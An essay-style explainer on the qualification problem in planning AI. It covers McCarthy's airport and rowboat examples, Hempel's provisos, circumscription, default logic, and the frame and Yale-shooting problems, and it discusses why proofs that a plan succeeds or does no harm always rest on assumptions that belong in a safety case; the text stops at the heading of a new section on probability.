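# The qualification problem in safety arguments for planning AI agents

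## Why no proof of a plan's success is unconditional

The qualification problem is that no one can list every condition that could stop an action from having its intended effect. John McCarthy named the problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He was trying to write down, in formal logic, the common knowledge a program would need to decide what to do, and he found that even a rule about crossing a river by boat had more exceptions than anyone could state.

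The qualification problem matters for safety because a planning agent chooses a sequence of actions by predicting their results. Examples include a robot that plans a route through a warehouse and a program that decides the order in which to restart a company's servers. Any claim that such a system will do its job, or will hurt nobody while doing it, relies on those predictions. A safety argument is reasoning from evidence and assumptions to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case is a documented safety argument together with its evidence. A mathematical proof that a plan will work is in some ways the best thing a safety case can include, but every such proof has conditions attached.

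### The trip to the airport

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1960, though later writers usually date it to 1959), McCarthy imagined sitting at his desk at home, with his car also at home, and wanting to go to the airport. The solution is to walk to the car and drive it to the airport. He wanted to know whether a program, which he called the advice taker, could deduce that solution from general facts in its memory.

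Some of the premises place things: I am at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, home and the airport are both in the county. Two more classify regions, since a home is small enough to walk across and a county is fit for driving. The premises that matter most here are the rules about what one can do. This is the rule for driving, with ∧ for "and":

at(I, car) ∧ at(car, a) ∧ drivable(r) ∧ at(a, r) ∧ at(b, r) → can(go(a, b, driving))

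In words, if I am at the car, and the car is at a place a, and some drivable region r contains both a and another place b, then I can go from a to b by driving. The program was to combine this rule with a similar one for walking, and with a rule that going to a place results in being there, to derive that walking and then driving would get McCarthy to the airport. The last sentence it derives is do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deducing that sentence triggers the walk.

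Stating exactly what such a program proves requires a few terms. A *state* is how things stand at one moment. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, called the complete state of the universe at an instant a "situation" and noted that nobody will ever describe one completely; a program has only some facts about it. An *action* turns one state into another. They wrote result(p, σ, s) for the state that results when a person p carries out σ, a single action or a whole plan, starting from s. An *effect* is what an action makes true. The *model* is the whole description of the world, including its possible states and the effects of actions, from which the planner derives its predictions. A *precondition* is a condition that must hold, according to the model, for an action to be possible or to have its stated effect. In McCarthy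 and Hayes's example of a safe, the preconditions are that a person is at the safe and has a key that fits it, and the effect of using the key is that the safe is open.

Write M for the sentences of the model, π for the plan, s₀ for the starting state, and A for the assumptions, meaning statements about the world on which the proof relies without proving them. Leaving out the person, what a planner can prove has this form:

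M, A ⊢ Goal(result(π, s₀))

The sign ⊢ means that the rules of logic lead from what stands on its left to what stands on its right. One can move the assumptions across it:

M ⊢ A → Goal(result(π, s₀))

Written this way, the theorem is an implication. If every sentence in M and A is true of the world, the man who carries out the plan will be at the airport. If a sentence that the derivation uses is false, the derivation is still valid, but it no longer shows where he will be. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged this, warning against regarding *result* as something defined in the world itself, when it exists "only in certain representations of the world". Yet the reasoning program they had in mind was to execute a strategy as soon as it could prove that the strategy would solve the problem, even though such a proof guarantees success only if its premises are true.

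In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel immediately objected that he could not see how an instruction to walk to the car followed from the premises, when it might be cheaper to call a taxi. He complained that the premises left out when the man had to be at the airport, how far away it was and how fast the car went, and he thought that a deductively sound version of the argument would have to be more complex by "many orders of magnitude". In his reply, McCarthy conceded much of this. He intended the logic to be faultless, "although its premises cannot be guaranteed", and the conclusion he wanted was the instruction to start walking, not the statement that the man is at the airport. He disagreed about what to do next, because he believed that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the toy version and that whoever solved them there could easily add complexity.

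*Getting to the Airport*, by Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, gave a clear answer to the taxi objection some forty years later. A plan does not follow from a planning problem, since several plans may satisfy the same problem. Planning by deduction instead requires a proof that the goal holds in the state a given plan leads to, and the theorem above has this form. This answer does not address Bar-Hillel's complaint about everything the premises leave out.

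### False, or too weak to act on

The rule for driving fails when the car has a flat tyre. The county is drivable, home and the airport are both in it, the car is at home and the man is in the car, so every condition on the left of the arrow holds, yet he cannot drive. Read as a general statement, the rule is therefore false, and it was false before the tyre went flat. The forecast "this plan gets me to the airport today" may still come true on most days, but it has no sound proof, because the derivation uses a false rule. A program that reasons by ordinary deduction also cannot set the exception aside. Once it is given the facts that the tyre is flat and that cars with flat tyres do not go, it can derive both that driving is possible and that it is not, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

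The obvious repair is to add conditions: the tyres are sound, the battery has charge, there is no accident on the way. Suppose the author of the rule stops after n of them. Then the rule is false again as soon as one more thing can go wrong. Suppose the author ends the list with "and so on" instead. Now the rule may well be true, but it has turned into

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ E → Goal

where E stands for whatever "and so on" covers. An agent that has verified C₁ to Cₙ is left with E → Goal. Nobody has spelled out E, so no observation will settle whether it holds, and the agent can never detach the goal from its condition. It has established that it will get to the airport if the remaining conditions for getting to the airport are in place. That is too weak to justify setting out, let alone to justify assuring somebody else that the plan will work.

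In conversation, people get around this with a phrase like "unless something prevents it". If the phrase covers anything that might stop the man from arriving, the sentence comes close to the tautology that he arrives unless he doesn't. It still has some content, because "I will get there by whistling" is a bad plan even when nothing interferes with the whistling. Someone who accepts the sentence about driving accepts that driving is the right sort of action and would fail only if some particular obstacle got in the way. But to conclude that it will arrive, the agent must also establish that nothing prevents it, which is as hard as establishing the long list.

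### The rowboat

McCarthy made the same point in 1977 with an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle doesn't explain how people use boats, so a program needs that knowledge from elsewhere to solve it. The simplest version is a rule that if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, somebody propels the boat to another point, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. McCarthy wrote that this rule is too rigid to be true, because anyone will admit that a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. If one amends the rule to cover these cases, a critic then demands the further qualification that a passing hawk must not drop a cow turd directly onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

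McCarthy did not want to fix in advance which circumstances might prevent the use of the boat, so he wanted the program to be able to hold that the boat can be used "unless something prevents it". He saw that this left the problem of "proving or at least conjecturing that nothing prevents the use of the boat". By adding "at least conjecturing", he conceded that a proof might not be available. His own proposal, circumscription, was openly a method of conjecture, in which the program assumes that the only objects of a given kind, such as obstacles, are those it can show to exist.

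McCarthy and Hayes had met the difficulty eight years earlier, without naming it, in an example about telephoning. A person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it should then be in conversation with the person at the other end. They noted that someone might have torn out the page or inked out the number, the caller might be blind, the company might have printed the entry wrongly, the other person might have got a telephone only recently, the system might be out of order, or the other person might be suddenly incapacitated. One can add a term to the rule for each of these, but there are always more to think of, and they judged it impractical to exclude each separately.

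Examples like these combine several difficulties that need different remedies. One is the number of possible exceptions. Torn pages and dead batteries are familiar problems, and any engineer could write a sentence that excludes them, but there are too many such sentences to write and far too many to check before every trip. More memory, faster sensors and more patient engineers all help with this, though the list may never be complete.

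They do not help with conditions that have never occurred to anyone, which is what the hawk stands for. There is no sentence to store and nothing to tell a sensor to look for. The model may even lack the terms in which somebody could write the sentence. A condition of this sort is an extreme case of an unmodelled condition, a fact that affects the outcome of a plan but has no place in the model. (Most unmodelled conditions are duller: the designers knew about them and left them out.)

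A plan can also fail because a condition changes after it is checked. Suppose a man looks out of the window and sees his car in the drive, but his daughter takes it to work while he is walking downstairs. His list of conditions included the car being there, and that was true when he checked. Checking again at the last moment shortens the interval in which things can go wrong but does not eliminate it, and some conditions, such as a clear road in half an hour's time, cannot be checked yet.

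None of this comes up in chess, because the rules fix every legal position and every effect of a move, and the pieces stay put between turns. This is one reason good planning in games is poor evidence that an agent will plan well in a kitchen or on a road.

### What stays the same, and what changes as well

The *frame problem* is the problem of stating concisely what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes ran into it in the telephone example, where they could not prove from their premises that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add a statement to that effect, and they calculated that n actions and m changeable facts might require mn such statements. Lifschitz and colleagues point out the same problem in the airport example, where the original premises don't guarantee that the car is still at home once the man has walked to it. In 1977 McCarthy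 suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, though he added that the reduction had not been fully carried out. "The car stays where it is unless something moves it" has the same form as "the boat gets across unless something prevents it", so a general way of concluding that nothing interferes would serve for both.

The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects, the changes that follow from what an action does directly. When the man goes to the airport, the direct effect is that he is at the airport. He is then also in every region that contains the airport, and no longer in any region separate from it. Listing such consequences for every action would be hopeless, so Lifschitz and colleagues derive them from general laws, for example that whatever is at a place is also at any larger place around it. A model can use the same law either to generate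 side effects or to treat any action that would break the law as impossible. Logic alone does not settle which use is right, and the modeller's choice changes what the planner predicts.

Lifschitz and colleagues thought that the discovery of the frame problem, together with the invention of formal methods that can solve it, might be the most significant development in the study of reasoning about actions. Such a solution lets a modeller state briefly that things stay as they are by default, but it does not guarantee that the car will still be in the drive. Their own treatment of the airport trip, from which a program did generate the two-step plan, relies on similar stipulations. An action counts as executable if there is no evidence to the contrary, and "drivable" means only that the distances in a region are not too large, so the road may still be blocked. They also chose the relevant premises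 themselves, and wrote that researchers had about as little to offer as in 1959 on how a program might choose them. That was a judgement on the field around 2000, but the theorem depends just as much on the choice of premises whether a person or a machine makes it.

### Reaching the goal and doing no harm

A safety argument often requires the claim that the plan does no harm, rather than the claim that it succeeds. Neither claim implies the other. The man's plan fails harmlessly if the car will not start and he misses his flight, and it succeeds but causes harm if he knocks down a cyclist and keeps driving, reaching the airport on time.

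Let s₁ be the state after the first action, s₂ the state after the next, and so on to the end of the plan. The claim of no harm then has this form, with its own assumptions A′:

M, A′ ⊢ ¬Harm(s₀) ∧ ¬Harm(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Harm(sₙ)

The sign ¬ means "not". This theorem is just as conditional as the other one, but on different conditions. A charged battery matters a great deal for arriving but hardly at all for harm at the kerb. That harm depends more on whether somebody is behind the car when it backs out, which may make no difference to the arrival.

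Because an agent can always do nothing, the claim that it will cause no harm is sometimes easier to free of conditions than the claim that its plan will succeed. But whether stopping is harmless also depends on where and when the agent stops. A car that stops on a level crossing is not safe, and neither is a robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient.

In other respects, "no harm" is harder to prove. The goal of the trip is a single condition named in advance, whereas harm is open-ended, and the model needs a term for each kind that matters. If the model contains no cyclists, the planner can easily prove that the plan injures none, but the proof is worthless. Most harm that a plan does is also a side effect, so the proof depends on the model including every indirect effect and on the assumption that everything else stays the same. The formula also stops at sₙ, the end of the plan,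 so it misses any harm that comes later. If a man leaves his engine running in a closed garage, his plan may pass every test because the fumes build up after it ends.

### Hempel's provisos

Carl Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) describes the same difficulty even in physics, whose laws are as reliable as any. Suppose someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the pieces side by side on long thin threads. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will turn until they lie in a straight line. A strong external magnetic field or a draught would prevent this. The theory does not guarantee that there is no draught, so the prediction needs an extra premise, usually unstated, that nothing disturbs the magnets. Hempel called such premises provisos.

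He did more than give examples. A proviso, on his account, is an assumption of completeness: in the case at hand, no factors are present that affect the outcome other than those already taken into account. He was careful to separate this from the demand that a scientist use all the available evidence. One can meet that demand by being diligent. A proviso concerns what is actually there, known or not. For two stars that orbit each other, with T for Newton's theory, S₁ for the masses, positions and velocities now, and S₂ for the state at a later time, he wrote the inference like this:

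(P · S₁ · T) → S₂

P is the proviso, which must exclude electric, magnetic and frictional forces, radiation pressure and, he added, any "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". This is essentially the planner's theorem, with P in place of A.

In this case, one can state P precisely. Newton's second law concerns the total force on a body, so one can write that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other, a point for which Hempel thanked the philosopher Michael Friedman. But anyone who applies that sentence to an actual pair of stars has to assume that they have counted every force, and that assumption is itself a proviso. Stating the condition exactly does not help one know that it holds. The same is true of "Nothing prevents the use of the boat." Hempel did not think that using probabilities would remove the need for provisos either, because the theory of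 magnetism contains no law about how often draughts occur.

Marc Lange (1993) illustrated the problem with the law of thermal expansion, by which a metal bar of length L₀ changes its length by ΔL = kL₀ΔT when its temperature changes by ΔT, where k is a constant for the metal. The law fails if someone is hammering one end of the bar inward. As Earman and Roberts (2013) report it, Lange's version of the problem is a dilemma: a typical law statement either states a relation that does not hold, and so is false, or is shorthand for a claim that states no relation. The rule for driving fails in the same two ways. Earman and Roberts reply that it is a mistake to look for the truth conditions of laws hedged with "other things being equal", and that once the confusions are cleared up, the remaining problem is scientific, not philosophical. They may be right about physics, where we can learn what interferes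 with magnets by studying magnets. But their reply is less help for a planning agent, which has to act before anyone has finished studying what can interfere with its plan in a kitchen.

Hempel described some of the ways physicists work with provisos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that something unlisted was pulling on the planet. It turned out to be Neptune. But if scientists may blame every failed prediction on some unnamed disturbance, the theory no longer predicts anything. In the same way, designers who blame every failed plan on outside interference will never find out that their model is wrong. Hempel thought that in ordinary times scientists avoid this problem by looking only for disturbances of kinds that accepted theories recognise, such as friction or stray fields, and excluding diabolic ones. That makes the search finite,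 but it also limits the search to what people already believe could interfere, which may not include the actual cause. Hempel mentioned a photographic plate that blackened inside a closed desk drawer because of a kind of radiation nobody had known about.

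## Assuming that nothing is abnormal unless there is evidence

A planning agent may have only seconds to look for obstacles, while astronomers could take years to find out what was pulling on Uranus. Because of this time limit, the logicians who took up McCarthy's problem thought an agent should be able to conclude that its plan will work without ruling out every obstacle, and should withdraw that conclusion when it learns of one.

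The stock example of the qualification problem, often credited to McCarthy, is a potato in the tail pipe of a car. A blocked tail pipe stops the engine from starting, but drivers don't check for a potato before turning the key. In *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, Thielscher (1996) calls this ignorance rational. An agent that waited until it was certain the car would start would never leave. Waiting can also do harm. For example, an ambulance crew that examined the exhaust before every call would take longer to reach patients.

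McCarthy also argued, in *Circumscription* (1980), that people already assume nothing is abnormal unless they have evidence. He describes giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When bridges are excluded, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle could state that there is no other way across and that nothing is wrong with the boat, but McCarthy thought adding this would be cheating, because people solve the puzzle without being told. He wanted a form of reasoning that would let a program do the same.

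### Why deduction cannot take anything back

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*: adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a sentence q follows from a set of premises A, and B contains everything in A and perhaps more, then q follows from B as well:

if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q

A proof from A is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, a premise in A, or a consequence of earlier sentences in the list. Every premise in A is also in B, so the same list is a proof from B.

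Suppose a program has deduced that the engine will start, and somebody then tells it about the potato. The old proof is still valid, so the program now has a contradiction, as it did with the flat tyre. McCarthy pointed out that adding axioms or ordinary rules of inference won't help, because proofs in the enlarged system have the same structure. The program needs *nonmonotonic* reasoning, in which a new fact may cancel an old conclusion.

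Vladimir Lifschitz proposed in 1993 that new observations, at least, should only add to what a theory of actions entails and never remove anything. Thielscher rejects even this limited requirement in the case of the qualification problem, because observing a potato in the tail pipe should make the driver give up the belief that the car will start.

### Keeping abnormality to a minimum

The usual device is a predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". A rule for starting a car might be:

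¬running(s) ∧ ¬Ab(start, s) → running(result(start, s))

In words, if the engine is not running in state s, and nothing abnormal stands in the way of starting it, then it runs after one starts it. Known obstacles go in separate sentences:

clogged(s) → Ab(start, s)
flat_battery(s) → Ab(start, s)

An engineer who thinks of another obstacle adds another line without changing the rule. But the agent still needs ¬Ab(start, s) before it can conclude anything, and no amount of checking will establish that.

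Circumscription formalizes the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless there is evidence. It considers every scenario, meaning every complete way things could be, in which all the sentences are true. Logicians call these scenarios "models" of the sentences, but "scenario" avoids confusion with the planner's model. One scenario is less abnormal than another if the other has all the same abnormalities and at least one more. Circumscribing Ab means keeping only the minimal scenarios, those for which no less abnormal scenario exists, and accepting whatever is true in all of them. The comparison is by inclusion, not by number. If one scenario has only a flat battery and another has only a clogged pipe, both may be minimal, because neither set of abnormalities contains the other.

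If the program is given only the fact that the engine is off, some possible scenarios have a clogged pipe, some have a flat battery, some have an abnormality with no listed cause, and some have nothing abnormal. The program ranks the scenarios with nothing abnormal above all the others. The engine starts in all of them, so the program concludes that it will start. If the program is also told that the pipe is clogged, starting is abnormal in every remaining scenario, and the program no longer reaches that conclusion.

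This version of circumscription lets all other facts vary when it compares scenarios. McCarthy's version of 1980 held them fixed, and he expressed it as a formula. Let A(P) be the known facts about a predicate P, and let Φ be any condition that one can write in the same language:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

If the facts about P would also be true of Φ, and everything that satisfies Φ satisfies P, the formula lets the program conclude that only things that satisfy Φ satisfy P. In his simplest example, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. If P is "is a block" and Φ is "is A, B or C", the program can conclude that there are no other blocks. It can no longer conclude this if somebody adds that D is a block.

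He applied the same formula to obstacles. Suppose a program has to move block A onto block C, and its knowledge includes three conditions that would each prevent the move: one of the objects is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or A is too heavy. If Φ is a condition that nothing satisfies, the formula reduces to the statement that if A and C are blocks, both are clear, and A is not too heavy, nothing prevents the move. McCarthy added that the truth of the result "depends on how good the program was in finding all the relevant statements".

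Circumscription requires a language with terms for obstacles in general, so that one can write sentences such as "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". Its results also depend on the choice of predicates. McCarthy noted that it gives different results depending on whether one describes a stack of blocks by what is on what, by what is above what, or by heights and positions. Two engineers who agree on every fact about a machine could therefore reach different default conclusions about its safety if they express those facts with different predicates.

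In the same year, Raymond Reiter published default logic, which treats such assumptions as extra rules of inference. For the car, the rule is that if ¬Ab(start, s) is consistent with everything known, the program concludes ¬Ab(start, s). This is closer to how an engineer would put it, and programs already used similar devices. McCarthy considered default logic less general. If the default is that a given block is not on block A, the program can conclude this for each block in turn, but it needs another default to conclude that no block is on A. However, default logic has the advantage that a rule can test one sentence for consistency and conclude a different one. This matters for safety, as McCarthy's railway crossing example shows later.

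### What an action leaves alone

Defaults about obstacles are of little use unless the agent can also infer what its actions leave unchanged, which is the frame problem. A model with ten actions and twenty *fluents* (facts that can change) has 200 action-fluent pairs. For every pair except the few in which the action changes the fluent, the modeler needs one axiom by which the fluent stays true if it was true and another by which it stays false if it was false. That makes nearly 400 frame axioms.

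Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, replaced them with one *successor state axiom* for each fluent. For a fluent F, it has this form:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for all the ways in which the action a can make F true, and γ⁻ for all the ways in which it can make F false. So F is true after the action just in case the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. Twenty axioms now do the work of 400. For a robot that can hold things, one of them might be:

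holding(x, result(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x) ∨ (holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(x))

Suppose the robot is holding a cup before an action but not after it. The left side is then false, so both parts of the right side must be false. Since the robot was holding the cup, the action must have been putting it down. Andrew Haas had already proposed this conclusion as an axiom in 1987, according to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*.

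In a kitchen, a successor state axiom about a cup is plainly false, because the cup may slip or a child may take it. The axiom's double arrow, meaning "if and only if", turns a list of causes into a list of all the causes. This is Hempel's proviso that nothing else interferes, but stated as a fact rather than as a default that evidence could override. Successor state axioms belong to ordinary monotonic logic, so if a program detects the cup on the floor and has recorded that it did not put it down, its theory becomes contradictory. The axioms solve the problem of writing down what stays the same by assuming that their author has left nothing out.

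*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential one. The inferential problem remains because a program that uses these axioms must still carry each unchanged fact forward through every step of the plan.

In 1986, McCarthy suggested handling the frame problem with the same abnormality predicate. Any change during an action would count as abnormal, and circumscription would keep the changes to a minimum. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a counterexample, published in 1987 and now known as the Yale shooting problem. Thielscher retells it in *The Qualification Problem*. Somebody with a loaded gun waits for a moment and then shoots at a turkey. One expects the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the turkey to die, so that the death is the only abnormal change. But in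 another scenario the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the turkey survives, which also involves only one abnormal change. Both scenarios are minimal, so the program cannot conclude that the turkey dies.

### A potato in the tail pipe

In 1987, Lifschitz noticed a counterexample of the same kind for the qualification problem. In Thielscher's version, somebody pushes a potato into a car's tail pipe and then tries to start the car. Each action works unless something abnormal prevents it, such as the potato being too heavy to lift.

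We would expect the potato to go in and the engine to fail to start, which makes starting the engine the only abnormal action. But if the potato is too heavy, it never reaches the tail pipe and the engine starts, so the only abnormal action is pushing in the potato. Each scenario contains an abnormality that the other lacks, so both are minimal, and the program can conclude only that one of the two actions will fail.

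The scenario with the heavy potato is absurd because nothing suggests that the potato is heavy. The program assumes it only to avoid a later abnormality, which doesn't need to be avoided because a blocked engine is expected after the pipe is blocked. The problem also goes beyond strange plans. Thielscher describes a robot that can either move a block or glue it to the table, and proves that some minimal scenarios rule out both actions at the start. Since neither action is possible in every minimal scenario, the robot cannot conclude that it is able to do anything.

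Thielscher's remedy is to treat "this action is disqualified" as a fluent, written disq(a). The program assumes by default that disq(a) is false in the initial state. After that, disq(a) behaves like any other fluent: actions can make it true or false, directly or through their side effects, and otherwise it stays as it was. The example needs three laws:

potato_in_pipe → clogged
disq(start) ↔ clogged
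disq(push) ↔ heavy

The program also needs statements about the direction of causation, so that a potato in the pipe causes the pipe to clog, and a clogged pipe causes disq(start) to become true. Before anyone acts, the expected scenario contains no abnormalities, while the other already contains a heavy potato and a disqualified push, so the program discards the other scenario. It then computes that pushing in the potato puts it in the pipe, which clogs the pipe and disqualifies starting. The defaults don't interfere with these steps because they apply only to the initial state. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) offers a way to combine solutions to the frame and qualification problems within circumscription.

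The same laws help to explain failures. Suppose the author lists four causes:

disq(start) ↔ clogged ∨ no_petrol ∨ flat_battery ∨ engine_fault

If the car does not start, although the pipe is clear and there is petrol in the tank, the program infers that the battery is flat or the engine is faulty. This is useful to a mechanic. But the double arrow again means that the known causes are the only possible ones, so if the real cause is a fifth one, the program will still conclude with certainty that the battery or the engine is at fault.

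Some failures fit none of the causes listed in the model. Suppose the engine fails to start, then starts after the driver waits, even though waiting changes nothing in the model. A flat battery would explain the failure, but the battery would still be flat after the wait, and every other listed cause would persist in the same way. For these cases Thielscher adds "miraculous" disqualifications, in which a particular sequence of actions fails for no reason that the model contains. The program minimises these before it minimises anything else, so it uses one only when no listed cause can explain what happened.

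This lets the program keep reasoning after an inexplicable failure, where a simpler program would be stuck with a contradiction, but it does not help the program anticipate the failure. Before anything has gone wrong, the set of miracles is empty for both a careful model and a careless one, and both give the unqualified prediction that the plan will work.

In the later paper, Thielscher adds "accidents", failures that do not normally recur. When a robot drops a block for the first time, it assumes an accident and tries again. If it drops the same block a second time, it prefers the explanation that the block cannot be carried. The modeler writes these preferences by hand, as a ranking of sets of assumptions. Treating the first drop as an accident and trying again is sensible for toy blocks, but if the robot is lifting a patient, the first drop could cause serious injury.

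When outcomes are nondeterministic, a default can give a wrong prediction even if the hazard is in the model. Erik Sandewall suggested the case of a car parked where someone is known to put potatoes in tail pipes. After a wait, there may or may not be a potato in the pipe. Chronological ignorance, an earlier method by Yoav Shoham, assumes that there is no abnormality unless one can be proved, starting with the earliest times. It gets the original potato example right, because it assumes first that the push succeeds. But it also predicts that the parked car will start, since nobody can prove that there is a potato in the pipe. Thielscher's method keeps both outcomes of the wait, so it does not predict whether the car will start. This difference matters for a safety argument because treating "not proved" as "false" dismisses hazards that are explicitly included in the model.

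Thielscher also leaves a practical difficulty open. A default applies only if it is consistent with everything in the program's knowledge base. A standard reasoning system checks this by considering and ruling out each possible obstacle, which is the work the default was meant to spare the agent. He thought the solution might be some parallel architecture that leaves a law about obstacles inactive until a piece of information activates it.

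### Deriving obstacles from general laws

Something still has to supply the lists of obstacles. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith wanted a program to work obstacles out from general laws about its surroundings, such as the law that two objects cannot be in the same place. They were concerned with obstacles that are too numerous to write down or take too much computation to check. They set aside obstacles that the model's language has no words for, such as McCarthy's hawk.

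Their case against lists begins with two blocks on a floor. A robot cannot move block A to a place that B occupies, so the programmer writes a rule that an occupied destination disables the move. But if a rod connects A and B, B moves along with A and is out of the way by the time A arrives, so the programmer amends the rule to exempt connected objects. If a third block, C, is where B would have to go, the rule needs another amendment. Each amendment has to cover side effects of the move, and the number of possible side effects grows quickly as the surroundings become more complicated. Even without rods, a room with n blocks has n − 1 occupied destinations for each block, so the program must store on the order of n² obstacles.

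Ginsberg and Smith proposed working out the result of an action, including its side effects, while ignoring the law that two blocks cannot share a place, and then checking whether the result breaks that law. If A moves and takes B with it to an empty place, the law holds and the move succeeds. If C is already in B's new place, two blocks end up in one place, so the program concludes that the move is impossible, without anyone having written a rule about rods and third blocks. They also showed that confirming there is no such obstacle takes essentially no extra computing, because the program has already constructed the relevant proofs to find the result.

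The method must distinguish laws that can block an action from laws that only produce side effects. Ginsberg and Smith illustrate this with a potato in a car's exhaust. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, and a program can satisfy that law by concluding either that the car will not start or that the potato will fly out. The first conclusion is right for a car, but a potato in the space shuttle's exhaust nozzle would probably not prevent a launch. Because the law doesn't determine which conclusion is right, whoever describes the domain has to specify which laws may block each action. Some obstacles also don't follow from any general law. For example, if a robot's arm cannot lift a whole stack of blocks, someone has to write that down as a fact about the arm.

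In another of their examples, a pulley links two blocks so that each moves towards the other, and the robot tries to move one of them to the halfway point. If the author has marked the link between the blocks as a statement the program may not give up, the program concludes that the move is impossible, because both blocks would end up in the same place. Without that mark, the program gives up the link and concludes that the move will succeed and the pulley will break. Whether the program predicts a harmless failure or some damage therefore depends on a label the author chose, regardless of how strong the pulley is.

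Winslett, in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988), objected that Ginsberg and Smith's approach confuses the state of the world with its description. An action should change the world as little as possible, but their program changes the list of sentences as little as possible, which can give a different result. In her example, Aunt Agatha sends a robot to rearrange her living room, which has two ventilation ducts in the floor. She first asks it to put the television on one of the ducts, so the program records that the television is on duct 1 or duct 2. Next she asks for duct 1 in particular, and the program adds that the television is on duct 1, keeping the earlier sentence because it is still true. Finally she asks the robot to take the television off duct 1. The program deletes the sentence that placed it there, adds that it is not on duct 1, and keeps "duct 1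 or duct 2". Together, the remaining sentences imply that the television is on duct 2, when it could be anywhere except duct 1.

The program reaches a false conclusion even though its information about every request is accurate, which is worse than reaching no conclusion. Winslett also reports counterexamples to the test for obstacles. Her alternative considers every state the world might be in and changes each one as little as the action requires, so rewording the facts does not change the result. The result does depend on which kinds of change the author ranks as least likely. Without such a ranking, Agatha's furniture could end up almost anywhere after a few requests.

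### Glasgow to Moscow without a ticket

McCarthy (2001) illustrated the purpose of this work in a short note on air travel. A traveller in Glasgow has a ticket and wants to get to Moscow via London. To fly from one city to another, he must be in the first city and have a ticket and a flight to take. Circumscription limits the preconditions, effects and unplanned events to those the facts require, so the program infers that flying to London and then to Moscow will get him there.

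If we then add the fact that he loses his ticket in London, without changing any of the old premises, the program can no longer infer that the original plan works. But it can infer that a longer plan works, in which he buys another ticket in London before flying on. A deductive planner with the same preconditions would have had to prove beforehand that he would not lose his ticket. This program assumes that he won't, and revises the plan when that assumption fails.

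The recovery works because McCarthy had already supplied the facts it needs. The model included the effects of losing a ticket and of buying one before anyone mentioned a loss, although they made no difference to the first plan. If volcanic ash closes London airport and the model has no term for closures, no one can add a sentence saying so, and the program will keep recommending the flight. McCarthy also described the article as tentative. He had adapted a formalism by Lifschitz and had heard that his changes were incorrect.

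McCarthy also explained why a single abnormality condition will not cover everything else that air travel requires, such as being clothed, not being lame and speaking English. One could say that a traveller who fails any of these conditions is abnormal, and then assume that he is normal. But one would still have to mention every condition to circumscribe it. And a lame traveller remains abnormal even if the airline provides a wheelchair, so the program can no longer use his normality to conclude that he meets the other conditions. McCarthy thought that one might keep track of the exceptions and require only that each be resolved, but he did not work this out.

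### Conjectures in a safety argument

The main benefit for a safety argument is that the assumption becomes explicit. If a proof relies on ¬Ab(start, s), an assessor can see where somebody decided to stop looking for obstacles and ask what was done to justify that decision. The formalism also determines which conclusions must be withdrawn when engineers discover a new obstacle. Under ordinary deduction, they would have to find the false premise themselves and start again.

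But deriving the assumption by circumscription does not make it more likely to be true. McCarthy explained that a puzzle, by convention, contains nothing relevant beyond what it mentions or implies, so the solver can assume there is no bridge. Someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis and look around. Circumscription is a rule of inference in puzzles, he wrote, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". He added that a program that has made a plan this way might carry it out at once or first look for facts that require changing it. Circumscription does not determine which it should do.

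The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how thoroughly people looked for evidence, which the formalism does not record. Suppose two hospitals each have a delivery robot, and neither has any report of the robot blocking a fire door. Staff at the first hospital have watched the robot for six months and written down every obstruction, while nobody at the second has watched it at all. Both hospitals give a program the same input, which contains no sentence about blocked fire doors, so it draws the same conclusion about each. An assessor should give the absence of reports considerable weight at the first hospital and hardly any at the second.

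The direction of a default also matters. In McCarthy's railway example, someone wants to catch a train at a station on the far side of the tracks. If a train may be coming, it is unsafe to cross, and he should take the bridge. If he assumes that no train is coming unless there is evidence of one, he will cross the tracks. Assuming by default that a train is coming also fails, because he would think he was too late and give up. He needs a rule for inferring "it is unsafe to cross" from "there may be a train" without concluding that there is one. Reiter's rules can express this directly. McCarthy conceded that circumscription does not deal with possibility directly and might not be completely satisfactory here.

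So a default that works well for making plans may be wrong for approving them. *Tackling Qualification Problem* (2000) makes the related point that we should evaluate a solution by what it assumes the agent knows and by the kind of reasoning it is meant to support. The traveller to Moscow can reasonably assume that he will keep his ticket, because losing it costs him only the price of another. Nobody should assume that a track is empty just because there is no evidence of an obstacle. But if every possible obstacle counted as a reason to stop, the agent would again have to check for things like potatoes in the tail pipe. Somebody has to decide which obstacles are reasons to stop even when they are only possible. That depends on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and neither circumscription nor default logic measures these.

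## Putting a probability on failure

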